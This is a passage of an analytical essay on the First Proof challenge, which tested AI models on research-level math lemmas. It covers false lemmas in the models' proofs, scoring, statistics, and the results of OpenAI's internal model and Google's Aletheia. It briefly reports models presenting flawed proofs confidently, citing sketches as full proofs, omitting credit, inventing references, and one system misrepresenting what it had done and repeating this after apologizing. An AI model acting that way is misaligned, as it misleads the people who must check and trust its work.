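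If a uniform lattice has no elements of finite order except the identity, it is the fundamental group of a closed manifold, a compact space without boundary that looks like ordinary space near each point. An element of order two, such as a half-turn, fixes a point of the original space, so this construction fails. Weinberger asks whether a lattice Γ with such an element can still be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover is only required to have the rational homology of a point. Rational homology counts the holes in a space, ignoring any that disappear when multiplied by some nonzero integer. The projective plane, for example, has the rational homology of a point even though it contains a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point.

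The answer is no. The models tried to prove this with a fixed-point lemma based on the Lefschetz number, which is calculated from how a map acts on the holes of a space. For suitable compact spaces, Lefschetz's theorem guarantees that a map has a fixed point whenever this number is not zero. If the theorem also applied to the universal cover, the proof would be very short. The universal cover has the homology of a point, so the order-two element would have a nonzero Lefschetz number and would have to fix a point. This would be a contradiction, because only the identity element of the fundamental group can fix a point.

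But the universal cover of a space with an infinite fundamental group is not compact. Weinberger's counterexample to the lemma is a translation of the line, such as x → x + 1. It has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number in the models' sense, which uses a version of homology adapted to non-compact spaces, is −1. The ordinary version gives 1, which is also nonzero, so the lemma fails either way. Every continuous map of a closed interval to itself has a fixed point, but on the line all the points can move in the same direction without reaching an end. The lemma would also imply that the circle does not exist, because the circle's fundamental group acts on the line by translations.

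Weinberger found the same false statement in the answers to both prompts, as Theorem 4 in one and Lemma 5 in the other. Some proofs relied instead on the Euler characteristic, the number of holes in even dimensions minus the number in odd dimensions, where a connected space counts as one hole in dimension zero. A double cover of a finite complex, a space built from finitely many simple cells, has twice the Euler characteristic of that complex, so its Euler characteristic is even. A space with the rational homology of a point has Euler characteristic 1, so it could not be such a double cover.

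This rule also fails for infinite spaces. The infinite-dimensional sphere is a double cover of infinite-dimensional projective space, and both have the rational homology of a point, so both have Euler characteristic 1. Weinberger constructs a three-dimensional example by taking the double cover of a projective plane with infinitely many spheres attached, then adding pairs of three-dimensional balls that cancel the remaining rational homology. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that one of Aletheia's two answers to question 7 contains the same mistake about Euler characteristics.

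### Why a better lemma would not have helped

A correct version of the Lefschetz argument proves less. Fowler (2012), in *Finiteness properties for some rational Poincaré duality groups*, applies it to a compact space between the manifold and its universal cover. He compares this space with another that has the same rational homology, on which the corresponding finite group may have fixed points. This shows that if the desired manifold exists, the fixed-point set of each nontrivial element must have Euler characteristic 0.

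This test sometimes rules a group out. Reflecting a circle fixes two points, which have Euler characteristic 2, so the group of reflections and translations of the line that comes from this example cannot be the fundamental group of such a manifold. This group is only an illustration, since it is not a lattice in a semisimple group. When the fixed points form a circle, their Euler characteristic is 0 and the test gives no contradiction.

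Fowler also proves a result in the other direction. If every component of the relevant fixed sets has Euler characteristic 0, then there is a finite complex with the required fundamental group whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point. Weinberger uses this to rule out the models' whole approach:

1. Take a lattice with an element of order two, in a semisimple group of matrices.
2. Multiply the associated space by a closed hyperbolic three-dimensional manifold, on which the finite group does nothing. The new fundamental group is again a lattice with an element of order two.
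3. Every fixed set is now a product with the three-dimensional manifold. Euler characteristics multiply in products, and a closed three-dimensional manifold has Euler characteristic 0, so every fixed set has Euler characteristic 0.
4. By Fowler's theorem, the required finite complex exists. It also satisfies rational Poincaré duality, a relation between holes of complementary dimensions that is characteristic of closed manifolds.

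The models' arguments used only the finiteness of the space and Poincaré duality. Abouzaid and colleagues report Weinberger's conclusion that all such proofs must fail. A valid argument of this kind would also rule out the complex in step 4, which does exist. A model could therefore keep replacing the false lemma without getting any closer to a proof. A proof would need to use some property that closed manifolds have and these complexes lack.

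The human proof, by Sylvain Cappell, Weinberger and Min Yan, does use such a property. They assume the manifold exists and reduce to the case where it has a double cover Y with a fixed-point-free involution, a map that is its own inverse. They compare Y with M, a manifold built from the lattice that has a corresponding involution with fixed points. Each manifold determines a class in the mod 2 homology of Γ. Using a cobordism, a higher-dimensional manifold that connects two others, they show that this class depends only on the points that the involution fixes. The class is therefore zero for Y, but it is nonzero for M. The known cases of the Novikov conjecture imply that the two classes are equal, which is a contradiction.

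*A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an outside, AI-assisted attempt, made the opposite mistake. It correctly used Fowler's criterion to obtain a finite complex, then relied on a chain of theorems from surgery theory to turn the complex into a closed manifold, and concluded that the answer was yes. The human proof shows that the complex cannot be turned into a closed manifold. Both attempts missed what makes the question hard, the difference between a closed manifold and a finite complex that resembles one.

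### Finding the errors

The question authors sometimes knew that a proof was wrong before they found the error. On question 8, Abouzaid could tell there was a gap because the models' answers did not cover compatibility, but he identified the false claim about disjoint neighbourhoods only "after a careful reading". On question 2, Nelson could see from the case n = 1 that the strategy could not work, and he then looked for the first claim about V that does not hold in general. A reader without this knowledge would have had to check every step, including a false result presented as standard.

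It can also be hard to tell whether an error is repairable. Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed the flawed Aletheia answer to question 7 before any mathematician judged it. Feng and colleagues had instructed the reviewing model to use the verdict "fixable" only if the core approach was sound. Deep Think gave that verdict and revised the proof, but the revision still relied on the false claim about Euler characteristics, and the human experts rated it critically flawed.

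Sun later used the same answer to test an automatic proof checker and described its error as highly concealed. GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting it precisely, because explicit counterexamples were scarce online and the model apparently had not learned one. Specialists usually assume in this setting that the Lie groups are groups of matrices, so a checker could also raise a false alarm about that assumption and miss the real mistake. To keep the test on the actual error, Sun stated the assumption explicitly and removed the second of the answer's two arguments, which depended on the first.

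The referees' reports on the second batch are a more systematic record of such errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned part of this record into a test for proof checkers. The test excludes one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and includes only those remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. It has 16 proofs containing 24 errors whose locations are identified.

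By October, the organizers' scoring took into account the effort of reading wrong proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution in the third batch could receive a negative score, while a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness. Under that rule, submitting the false fixed-point proof of question 7 could have scored worse than submitting nothing.

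## Why did the organizers conclude that the models struggled, and was that justified?

The organizers concluded only that the models had trouble with many of these ten questions, and eight failures out of ten justify that conclusion. The tests are much weaker evidence about research lemmas in general, because there were only ten questions and the organizers did not choose them at random.

### What the organizers claimed

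Abouzaid and colleagues wrote on 5 February that the best public systems, when given one attempt, "struggle to answer many of our questions". This claim covers only systems that anyone could use at the time, not the internal models at OpenAI and Google. It also covers only single queries, and the organizers expected that by interacting with the systems they could "coax the systems to produce better answers". Finally, it is limited to the organizers' own questions, which cover much less than research mathematics as a whole.

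The "best" systems were one from OpenAI and one from Google. The organizers do not report comparing them with other companies' models, and they tested no harnesses, although anyone could build one from public models. This probably made little difference. Howlett reported in March that the amateurs and mathematicians who built harnesses during the week of the challenge solved only one more problem.

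"Struggle" is a vague word, and the organizers had neither a pass mark nor human results for comparison. Kolda says that each question would normally take at least a graduate student with specialized knowledge, and OpenAI thought that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week. A single mathematician with one attempt at each of the ten would probably do badly too. The models therefore struggled by the standard of a specialist in each field. That standard is sensible for someone who wants a machine to prove a lemma, but falling short of it doesn't show that the models were worse than a typical mathematician working outside their own area.

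Outside reactions depended on what people had expected. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett in February that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an open Erdős problem, was somewhat disappointed. By March, when the companies' own attempts were also known, Williams said the organizers were "quite impressed" with the models.

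### The organizers' reasons

The organizers could hardly give examples on 5 February without revealing answers. Their reasons appear instead in the question authors' later comments and in interviews.

| No. | Solved? | What happened at the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | ChatGPT cited a sketch as a full proof, and other answers started from a false premise |
| 2 | No | The best answer relied on a supposedly standard result that is false |
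| 3 | No | The models used an excluded method or solved an older problem |
| 4 | No | The answer appealed to residue calculus without giving details |
| 5 | No, but close | The statement was right, but parts of the proof were sketchy or garbled |
| 6 | No | Gemini became vague, and ChatGPT admitted that it had no answer |
| 7 | No | The proofs relied on false general claims |
| 8 | No | The answers did not correctly join the local smoothings |
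| 9 | Yes | The argument was fidgety but essentially correct |
| 10 | Yes | The method was faster than the author's, but the answer did not credit its source |

Hairer's main complaint was that the models skimped on the crux of an argument. In the interview that The Star reprinted, he compared the result to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where to start and where to finish but not how to get there, and so writes "and therefore" and prays. This describes the failures on questions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 quite well. In each, an answer was vague, falsely reassuring or missing an argument at the point that most needed one. The comparison fits the other three less well. On question 7, for example, the models stated a definite lemma that was false, and on question 3 they avoided the hard part.

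The pattern continued in the second batch. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Srivastava described an unusual "texture" in some of those answers, with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest ones.

The organizers also complained that the models sounded confident whether or not they were right. The clearest evidence is question 9, where one answer proved that the required equations exist and others claimed that they do not. Someone who saw only one of these answers could not have told from its tone whether it was correct. Kolda has also seen a system misrepresent what it had done, apologize when she caught it, and do the same thing again. ChatGPT's admission on question 6 is an exception, so the models' confidence was at least slightly informative. But nobody measured it. A proper test would ask a model for the probability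 that each of its proofs is correct and compare these probabilities with the experts' verdicts.

When a model makes a confident mistake, someone has to spend time finding it. Abouzaid told Howlett that one lesson of the first round was how difficult checking can be, since the models make mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make. Litt gave two examples in the same article. A model may cite a real theorem but overstate it, or it may bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation.

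Even a company with its own mathematicians can miss such an error. OpenAI at first believed its internal model's answer to question 2 was likely correct. It changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

A given success rate is less useful when answers are hard to check. If a mathematician has to read ten answers to find two sound ones, each sound proof takes five careful readings on average, with some risk of accepting a wrong one. A model that solved the same two questions and declined the other eight would be much more useful. The difficulty of checking is a reason to care about wrong answers as well as right ones, but it isn't itself evidence that the models struggled.

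Models may be able to do some of this checking. Armstrong and colleagues found that models told to audit a proof with "ruthless rigor" could find errors even in proofs of problems they could not solve. Such audits help only if they are reliable, and the model that reviewed Aletheia's answer to question 7 judged a fatal error fixable.

### Opinions that went beyond the tests

Some of the organizers also expressed broader views about AI and mathematics, which news reports tended to mix with the results. For example, Kolda thinks AI is a poor collaborator because it has no opinion of its own, and heise's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* presents this view as an experience from her tests. She may well be right about collaboration, but the tests could not show whether a model can help decide what to work on, because the organizers gave the models fully stated questions and asked for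 proofs.

Hairer's best-known remark came from an email exchange with a high school student, who had asked whether mathematics would lose some of its magic once machines were much better at solving problems. Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". heise also reports that he was impressed by how confidently and correctly the models could string together known arguments and the calculations between them.

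The preliminary tests could have produced a counterexample to Hairer's remark, but they could not have confirmed it. A failed proof shows only that a model did not find the necessary idea on that attempt, not that it cannot have new ideas. The organizers also did not grade novelty, and their questions fell within existing frameworks, while new concepts often come from the earlier stages of research that First Proof left out.

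The two successes are hard to classify. The idea in the answer to question 10 was new to Kolda, but researchers in another field had already published it. On question 9, the model's proof differed from Kileel's but used the same equations, and a closely related theorem was in print.

The second batch provided better evidence, because Abouzaid and colleagues asked the referees to assess novelty. Its fifth problem was whether a certain equation with random noise can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same over time. One system proved that it cannot, and all three referees rated the answer essentially flawless. The system used a recent technique, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result.

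One answer to the third problem was more mixed. The problem concerns a weighted average of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the values of p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. One system proved that this holds for p = 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 upward, and the referees thought this family of cases was new. But the system missed the connection to a decades-old conjecture about sums of numbers, and the human authors regarded that connection as the main point of their solution.

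These answers contain new arguments, though perhaps not new concepts in Hairer's sense. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by October, OpenAI had released 372 results on open problems, 42% of them with complete computer-checked proofs. Hairer's remark is best read as describing what he had seen by February.

Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while mathematicians are trying to build the mathematics of the 21st. He presumably meant that the solutions rely more on explicit calculation than on concepts that organize a subject. The organizers' tests produced only two correct answers, too few to support much of a judgment about style, and the answer to question 9 seems not to fit his description, because the model's proof was more geometric than Kileel's and relied less on calculation.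 The answers to question 8 fit better, since repairing them would take long computations that Abouzaid's own proof avoids, but they were incorrect.

A referee in the second batch said something similar about a correct answer. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referee found that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". This is a drawback for a reader who wants to understand why a theorem is true, but it doesn't affect whether the model solved the problem.

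Some outsiders drew larger conclusions than the organizers did. Howlett opened his February article by saying that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". One round of single queries cannot show that, because it does not measure how fast the models are improving. Armstrong and colleagues called it short-sighted to conclude from one failed prompt that AI cannot do research mathematics. That is a fair criticism of the larger conclusion, which the organizers did not draw in their paper. Blumberg told Columbia News that it would be irresponsible to say machines could never produce new ideas, and that the models' abilities would probably change quickly.

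### From ten questions to research lemmas

It is fair to say, even without statistics, that the models failed on many of these ten questions. They were judged to have solved two, and a different judge might have changed that total by about one. Accepting question 5 would have made it three, and rejecting question 10 for its missing citation would have made it one, so the number of failures would still have been between seven and nine.

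Statistics become relevant when someone uses the result to estimate how models do on research lemmas in general. Suppose that the ten questions were a random sample of such lemmas, and let p be the share of all of them that the models would solve under the same conditions. In samples of ten, the observed share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/10). The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed share, here 0.2, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p:

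|0.2 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/10)

Solving this gives a range of about 6% to 51%. The range also shifts with the judgment calls on questions 5 and 10.

| Questions counted as solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

A system that could solve 40% of such lemmas would still solve two or fewer in about one out of every six sets of ten. The result therefore doesn't show whether a system rarely proves such lemmas or proves nearly half of them.

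Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because the Wilson interval accounts only for chance and the ten questions were not a random sample. They came from ten people's current work, and the organizers have published no results for the ten or so candidates they dropped. The score on the full set would be about 2 out of 20 (10%) if the models failed on all the dropped questions, and about 12 out of 20 (60%) if they solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the published record does not narrow the range.

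The organizers knew that their list could not support precise estimates. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that it "should not be considered a benchmark in its current form". Abouzaid also told Howlett that the organizers saw it as an experiment to get feedback. But their phrase "true distribution" encourages readers to generalize from the list despite these warnings.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws conjectures at random from recent papers, which removes the organizers' influence over which problems appear. But an open conjecture may be false or far too difficult, so a model's failure on one is hard to interpret. First Proof's questions all had known answers with short proofs, which makes each failure more informative, although the set is less representative.

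### Which way the design pushed the score

Several of the organizers' choices probably raised the score: the limit of about five pages, the exclusion of questions that depend on pictures, the assurance that each question had an answer, and Kolda's rewording of question 10.

The models also benefited because a question counted as solved if just one of about four answers was sound. The following estimate assumes that each question got exactly four answers and that the comments on questions 9 and 10 describe only those. Kileel accepted one answer to question 9 and mentions several wrong ones, so one or two of the four were right. Both systems solved question 10, so two to four of its answers were right. A user who sent each of the ten questions once, to a randomly chosen model with a randomly chosen prompt, would have received on average between 0.75 and 1.5 correct answers out of ten.

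The one-shot rule, by contrast, put the models at a disadvantage, at least compared with ordinary use, where Armstrong and colleagues say iteration is required. We can't tell from the organizers' tests how much difference iteration would have made. An expert's follow-up questions may also contain some of the mathematics, so a higher score with iteration could be partly due to the expert.

The effect of choosing ten questions from about 20 is less clear. The organizers may have passed over questions that the models had solved, which would have lowered the score. But they also excluded any question that the models could not restate in their own words, which may have raised it.

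Published near-answers probably helped with questions 9 and 10. They were not enough by themselves, because questions 1, 3 and 5 also had close relatives in print or online and the models solved none of them. By this rough classification, the models solved two of the five questions with a close relative and none of the other five. This fits Blumberg's explanation that the models solved the problems closest to the literature. But these results alone are weak evidence for it, because two successes placed at random among the ten questions would both fall among the five with a close relative 22% of the time. The second batch adds some support. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that, according to Williams, the unsolved problems in that batch tended to be further from anything in the literature, in subject or in proof ideas.

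Whether near-answers are a flaw depends on what the test is for. Real lemmas often resemble published results, and a mathematician using a model would be glad if it found them, so questions 9 and 10 are fair successes as tests of practical usefulness. They are poor evidence of how far AI can go beyond its training data and what it finds online, which was the goal Kolda described to the New York Times in an interview reprinted by The Star. The overlap caused the most concern for questions 1, 9 and 10, and the models solved none of the other seven.

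The judging could have biased the score in either direction. Authors who know the answer are hard to fool, but they may be impatient with an unfamiliar approach, and these authors had expectations about how the models would do. This matters little for most of the rejected answers, because the authors gave reasons that another specialist can check, such as a counterexample or a condition that the answer ignored. A second judge seems most likely to have disagreed on Question 5.

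Later grading suggests that experts' disagreements often don't affect whether an answer passes. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in the second batch, two referees disagreed over whether an answer to the first problem was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions, but both verdicts counted as a pass. The referees also debated whether an answer to the eighth problem needed major revisions or deserved rejection, but it would have failed either way. In the first batch, however, the seven mathematicians who read Aletheia's answer to question 8 disagreed about whether it should pass.

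The choices that raised the score strengthen the organizers' conclusion, because the models still failed on eight questions. The one-shot rule lowered the score, but the organizers stated that limit in their conclusion. The main remaining worry is that readers cannot tell whether the organizers' selection made the final ten questions harder for models than the original 20.

### Changes for the second and third batches

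The organizers called the second batch a benchmark and changed nearly every part of the method. They recruited outside contributors, so the same people no longer wrote the questions, ran the tests and judged the answers. An expert in the relevant field also checked each human solution before the test.

Each contributor wrote a statement in advance about their problem's novelty and difficulty. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, for example, estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction for their problem, and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying it. No system passed it, and the referees found serious gaps in the verification. Such predictions provide a baseline for judging whether the models struggled, which the first batch lacked.

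The organizers ran preliminary tests under terms that barred the companies from keeping any data. Gilbert describes this stage from a contributor's point of view in *First Proof, Second Proof*. There were again about 20 candidate problems, and the team wanted to know whether any were already "broken", meaning that a current model could solve them or come close. The contributors adjusted their wording to get the most out of the models, and one found that a model could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably. Gilbert also says that the model versions available under these terms did not search the web, which led to invented references.

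This protected the problems better, but the stricter screening increased the effect of selection, since the models in the preliminary tests had solved none of the final ten. A score on such a set measures how well a system does on problems that slightly earlier or weaker systems could not solve. It is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary lemmas the system can prove, which is probably higher.

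In February, outsiders ran their own systems, and nobody could verify how much human help they had used. Abouzaid told Howlett that if outsiders run a model that isn't public, "it's not clear what we're testing". For the second batch, the organizers therefore ran every system themselves. They started each one on a fresh rented server, gave it the same file of ten problems and allowed it 24 hours. They kept the one-shot rule. They also published the logs and harness code, so readers did not have to reconstruct the runs from comments. According to Moskowitz, the organizers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems the public could use.

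Referees now graded the answers blind. The organizers asked the referees to separate minor from major revisions by whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without further review. This rule is clearer than any in the first batch, and it would have helped with question 5.

The referees were not always independent of the questions, though. The problem authors suggested possible referees, and at least one author seems to have refereed an answer to his own problem. Abouzaid and colleagues quote a reviewer who was shocked that an answer to the second problem did not cite "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem. They remark that readers can deduce the reviewer's identity.

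First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that, for the third batch in October, the organizers raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so an answer like the one to question 10 could receive full marks for its mathematics and a low mark for failing to credit its source.

First Proof (2026) explains that the negative scores for wrong answers were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a correct solution, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. To maximize its total, a system should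 therefore answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. In February, by contrast, wrong answers carried no penalty.

At least one system, Anthropic's harness Siege, declined some problems, five of the ten. But the headline results were still counts of correct solutions, which don't distinguish a declined problem from a confident wrong proof.

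## Did other and later systems do better?

Other and later systems did better. On the same ten questions, an internal OpenAI model probably solved five in February and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six, for a total of eight different questions. On new questions, the best public system solved six of ten in June and nine of ten in October.

### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time on 14 February, just as the organizers released their answers. Howlett reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave six of the attempts a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI had withdrawn its claim for question 2 and stood by its answers to questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Several others were still under review. The organizers did not grade outside submissions, so the count of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on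 feedback from experts.

The model was still in training that week. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, first tried it on the weekend after the questions came out, and it solved questions 9 and 10, the same two the public models had solved. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including question 6 and, two days later, question 4. The five answers therefore came from several versions of the model.

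People also took part. OpenAI disclosed four kinds of involvement:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt.
- After experts had commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some questions, they chose the best of a few attempts.

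Suggesting a strategy contributes more than asking for clarification, because a person who can tell which failed attempt is worth retrying has done part of the work. OpenAI does not say which questions received which kind of help. It published an appendix of prompts and examples meant to simulate the exchanges, but only full transcripts would show what help each answer received. The company acknowledges that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Some of the five answers might not count under First Proof's ban on human mathematical input, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

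### Google's Aletheia

Feng and colleagues describe their method in much more detail. One part of Aletheia drafts proofs, another checks them, and the agent returns only drafts that pass. The team ran version A on the same base model as Gemini 3 Deep Think as of February 2026, and version B on Gemini's January base model. They pasted in the questions unchanged. Deep Think then reviewed each answer under a fixed prompt and rewrote it if it judged the flaws fixable. Nobody intervened before the final output. The team emailed the answers to the organizers at 11:07 p.m. on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed that the answers existed before the deadline.

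Together, the two versions solved six questions. Version A solved questions 2, 5, 9 and 10, and version B solved questions 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Neither gave a final answer to questions 1, 3, 4 or 6. Version B drafted an answer to question 3, but Deep Think rejected it.

Aletheia therefore produced 12 final answers, and most of the experts who read them accepted nine. In the organizers' runs, probably only three to six of about 40 answers were sound. For a mathematician who has to read every answer, this difference in reliability may matter more than solving six questions instead of two. The team designed Aletheia with this in mind, because they suspect many researchers would trade some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy.

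At least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, assessed the answers to each question. They disagreed only on question 8. Three outside specialists had accepted version B's answer before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. The final count was five to two in favour of the answer. A stricter standard would have lowered Aletheia's score to five.

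Several other verdicts changed after the deadline. The team had guessed that version B's answer to question 7 was wrong, because it arrived late and they had little expertise in the subject. They later found it correct, and Sun also treats it as valid. On question 8, three experts accepted version A's answer after a quick reading, but the team downgraded it to inadequate after reading it more closely. Early scores from anyone deserve some caution, since experts working for the company that built the system misjudged its proofs in both directions within a few days.

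### Where Aletheia went further than the public models

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best answer to question 2 had reduced the problem to finding a function V for which the integral ∫ V(g) ψ(−Q gₙₙ) dg is not zero. It had then looked for a V that cannot exist. Version A of Aletheia reached the same integral and finished the proof. Like Nelson, it used the newvector of the representation π, but it argued by contradiction:

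1. Suppose the integral is zero for the newvector and for every translate of it by an invertible integer matrix.
2. Group the matrices g by the remainders of their last row on division by pᶜ, where pᶜ is the conductor of π. Integrating the newvector over each group gives a function H of the remainders, and the integrals in step 1 are Fourier coefficients of H.
3. By assumption, all these coefficients are zero except those at vectors divisible by p. A function built only from the remaining coefficients does not change when its argument shifts by a multiple of pᶜ⁻¹.
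4. Averaging the newvector over a larger group of matrices would then give a nonzero function that this larger group leaves unchanged. The definition of the conductor rules out any such function in π.

In the 3-adic example from question 2, H equals 0, 1 and −1 at the remainders 0, 1 and 2. If every Fourier coefficient except the one at 0 were zero, H would be constant. H is not constant, so at least one of the sums is nonzero, and there is no need to evaluate a Gauss sum. The proof also avoids the functional equation used in Nelson's proof. Feng and colleagues considered it flawless apart from two citations that needed exact statement numbers.

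On question 10, version A improved on the fast method that the public models had found. That method goes through all q observed entries at every step of the iteration, while Aletheia does this once, in advance. In the small example for question 10, the numbers from Z are 2 and 3 for the observed entries in row 1, and 2 for the one in row 2, so the sums of squares are 13 and 4. Then 7 × 13 = 91 and 5 × 4 = 20 give the same result as before without another pass through the entries. For a higher rank r, an r × r matrix for each row replaces the sum of squares, and the work per step falls from about n²r + qr to about n²r + nr².

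With 100,000 observed entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 tensor and rank 10, this saves less than a tenth of the work per step. With 10 million observed entries, only 1% of the tensor, a step takes about 10 million operations instead of 110 million.

Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff reached the same bound without Aletheia by sampling several outputs from the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think and combining the best parts. They used their own judgment, which the organizers' protocol excluded, but they needed far less computation than Aletheia did.

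### Attempts with public models

Harnesses built from public models solved only one question beyond the two solved in the organizers' tests, and in March Howlett did not say which one. He counted eight questions solved by all AI systems, the same as the two companies' combined total, so one of the companies had presumably also solved the extra question.

People claimed better results than these. *A First Proof Sprint* describes an attempt in which Claude agents wrote proofs, OpenAI's Codex criticized them, and a person directed the work. The first drafts for all ten problems took less than two hours, and the whole effort took about 55 hours. In a 50-hour window, the two systems processed about 1.76 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), but most of these came from rereading the same material.

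The final summary lists questions 1, 2, 3 and 8 as closed and completely validated. But the proof for question 1 assumes that the Φ⁴₃ measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian free field, meaning that any event with probability zero under the free field also has probability zero under Φ⁴₃. This is false in three dimensions, and the organizers' models had relied on a closely related false premise. The error remained after a day or two of criticism by other models. The attempt had more modest success on other questions, including a computer-assisted proof of the inequality in question 4 for polynomials of degree 4.

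The table compares the organizers' results with those of the two companies. For OpenAI, "likely" means that, as of 20 February, the company still thought the answer had a high chance of being correct.

| No. | Organizers' tests | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | No | Claim withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
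| 3 | No | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | No | Likely | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | No, but close | Likely | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | No | Likely | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | No | Not claimed | Wrong | Correct |
| 8 | No | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct for 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Yes | Likely | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Yes | Likely | Correct | Correct |

By Howlett's March count, no system had solved question 1 or 3, leaving aside the solution to question 3 that Armstrong and colleagues had not finished auditing.

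Williams was surprised that each company had solved several questions that the other had not. OpenAI's model alone probably solved questions 4 and 6, and Aletheia alone solved 2, 7 and 8. She told Howlett that the ten questions were at the forefront of what AI models, "perhaps together with experts", could solve. Litt said that the models had performed better than he expected and that their capabilities were clearly improving very fast, but that they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Both reactions seem reasonable, though the remark about garbage applies less to the companies' results than to the public attempts, at least in Aletheia's case.

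### Why the companies did better

Howlett suggested that the companies might have had stronger unreleased models, better internal harnesses, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. They could also have made more attempts.

Human help may explain some of OpenAI's score, but it cannot explain Aletheia's if Feng and colleagues' account is right. Their account is fairly convincing because they published the raw prompts and outputs, although nobody outside Google ran the system. People did choose a preferred answer for each question.

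That selection added one or two questions to the total, since the versions solved four and five alone and six together. The public models had a similar advantage in the organizers' count, so choosing among final answers explains little of the gap. Aletheia also made many attempts internally, drafting and rejecting proofs before it returned anything, but this is part of what a harness does.

It is harder to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. If Version A used exactly the base model that the organizers had queried, then the harness raised the score to four. But the paper dates the base model only to February 2026, and the organizers ran their tests on the 4th and 5th, so Google may have updated the model in between.

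Computation was important. Each of Aletheia's solutions used more of it than the team's earlier solution of Erdős problem 1051, and question 7 took about ten times as much as anything the team had seen before.

The results of the public harnesses suggest that repeated calls to a February model were not enough, though their builders may have had weaker checks or less money. Lee's account suggests that the model itself mattered. His first trial produced the same two solutions as the public models, and the others came only after further training. But the later versions also had more attempts and some human guidance, so training may not be the only reason they did better.

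By late 2026, there was a clearer case of a harness making the difference. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a search for an algebraic proof of a criterion of Miyaoka and Mori, from which a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture follows. Three mathematicians failed to get the algebraic proof from GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface, even after many rounds of guidance. A harness called Pharos, running GPT-6 Astra, found one in just under 20 hours without human help. It established 273 facts and used four of them in the final proof. With hints from experts at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours.

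One success of this kind is weak evidence of how often harnesses help. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warns that much of the evidence about AI in mathematics has severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the human scaffolding and the computing cost. OpenAI's February submission gives neither the number of attempts nor the cost. Aletheia's paper gives more information on both, but its team evaluated its own system.

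The better results probably came from a combination of better models and harnesses that used much more computation, with some human help in OpenAI's case. To the extent that better models were responsible, the February finding was likely to go out of date as soon as the companies released them. Single queries understated what public models could already do for someone willing to pay, to the extent that harnesses and computation made the difference. Human help doesn't affect the finding, which was about systems working alone. The organizers' claim holds in every case because they limited it to public systems with one attempt.

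### Rerunning the questions

No one seems to have published a rerun of all ten questions on newer public models. A score from such a rerun would be hard to interpret, because the answers have been online since mid-February.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the June questions, including three that no official entrant had passed. The paper appeared in October, about four months after the human solutions became public. An AI model, rather than a panel of referees, accepted nine of the answers, and the tenth was only partial. Ansatz may well be better than the June systems, but this score doesn't show by how much.

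### New questions in June

The second batch avoided these problems by testing four systems on ten new questions with blind grading.

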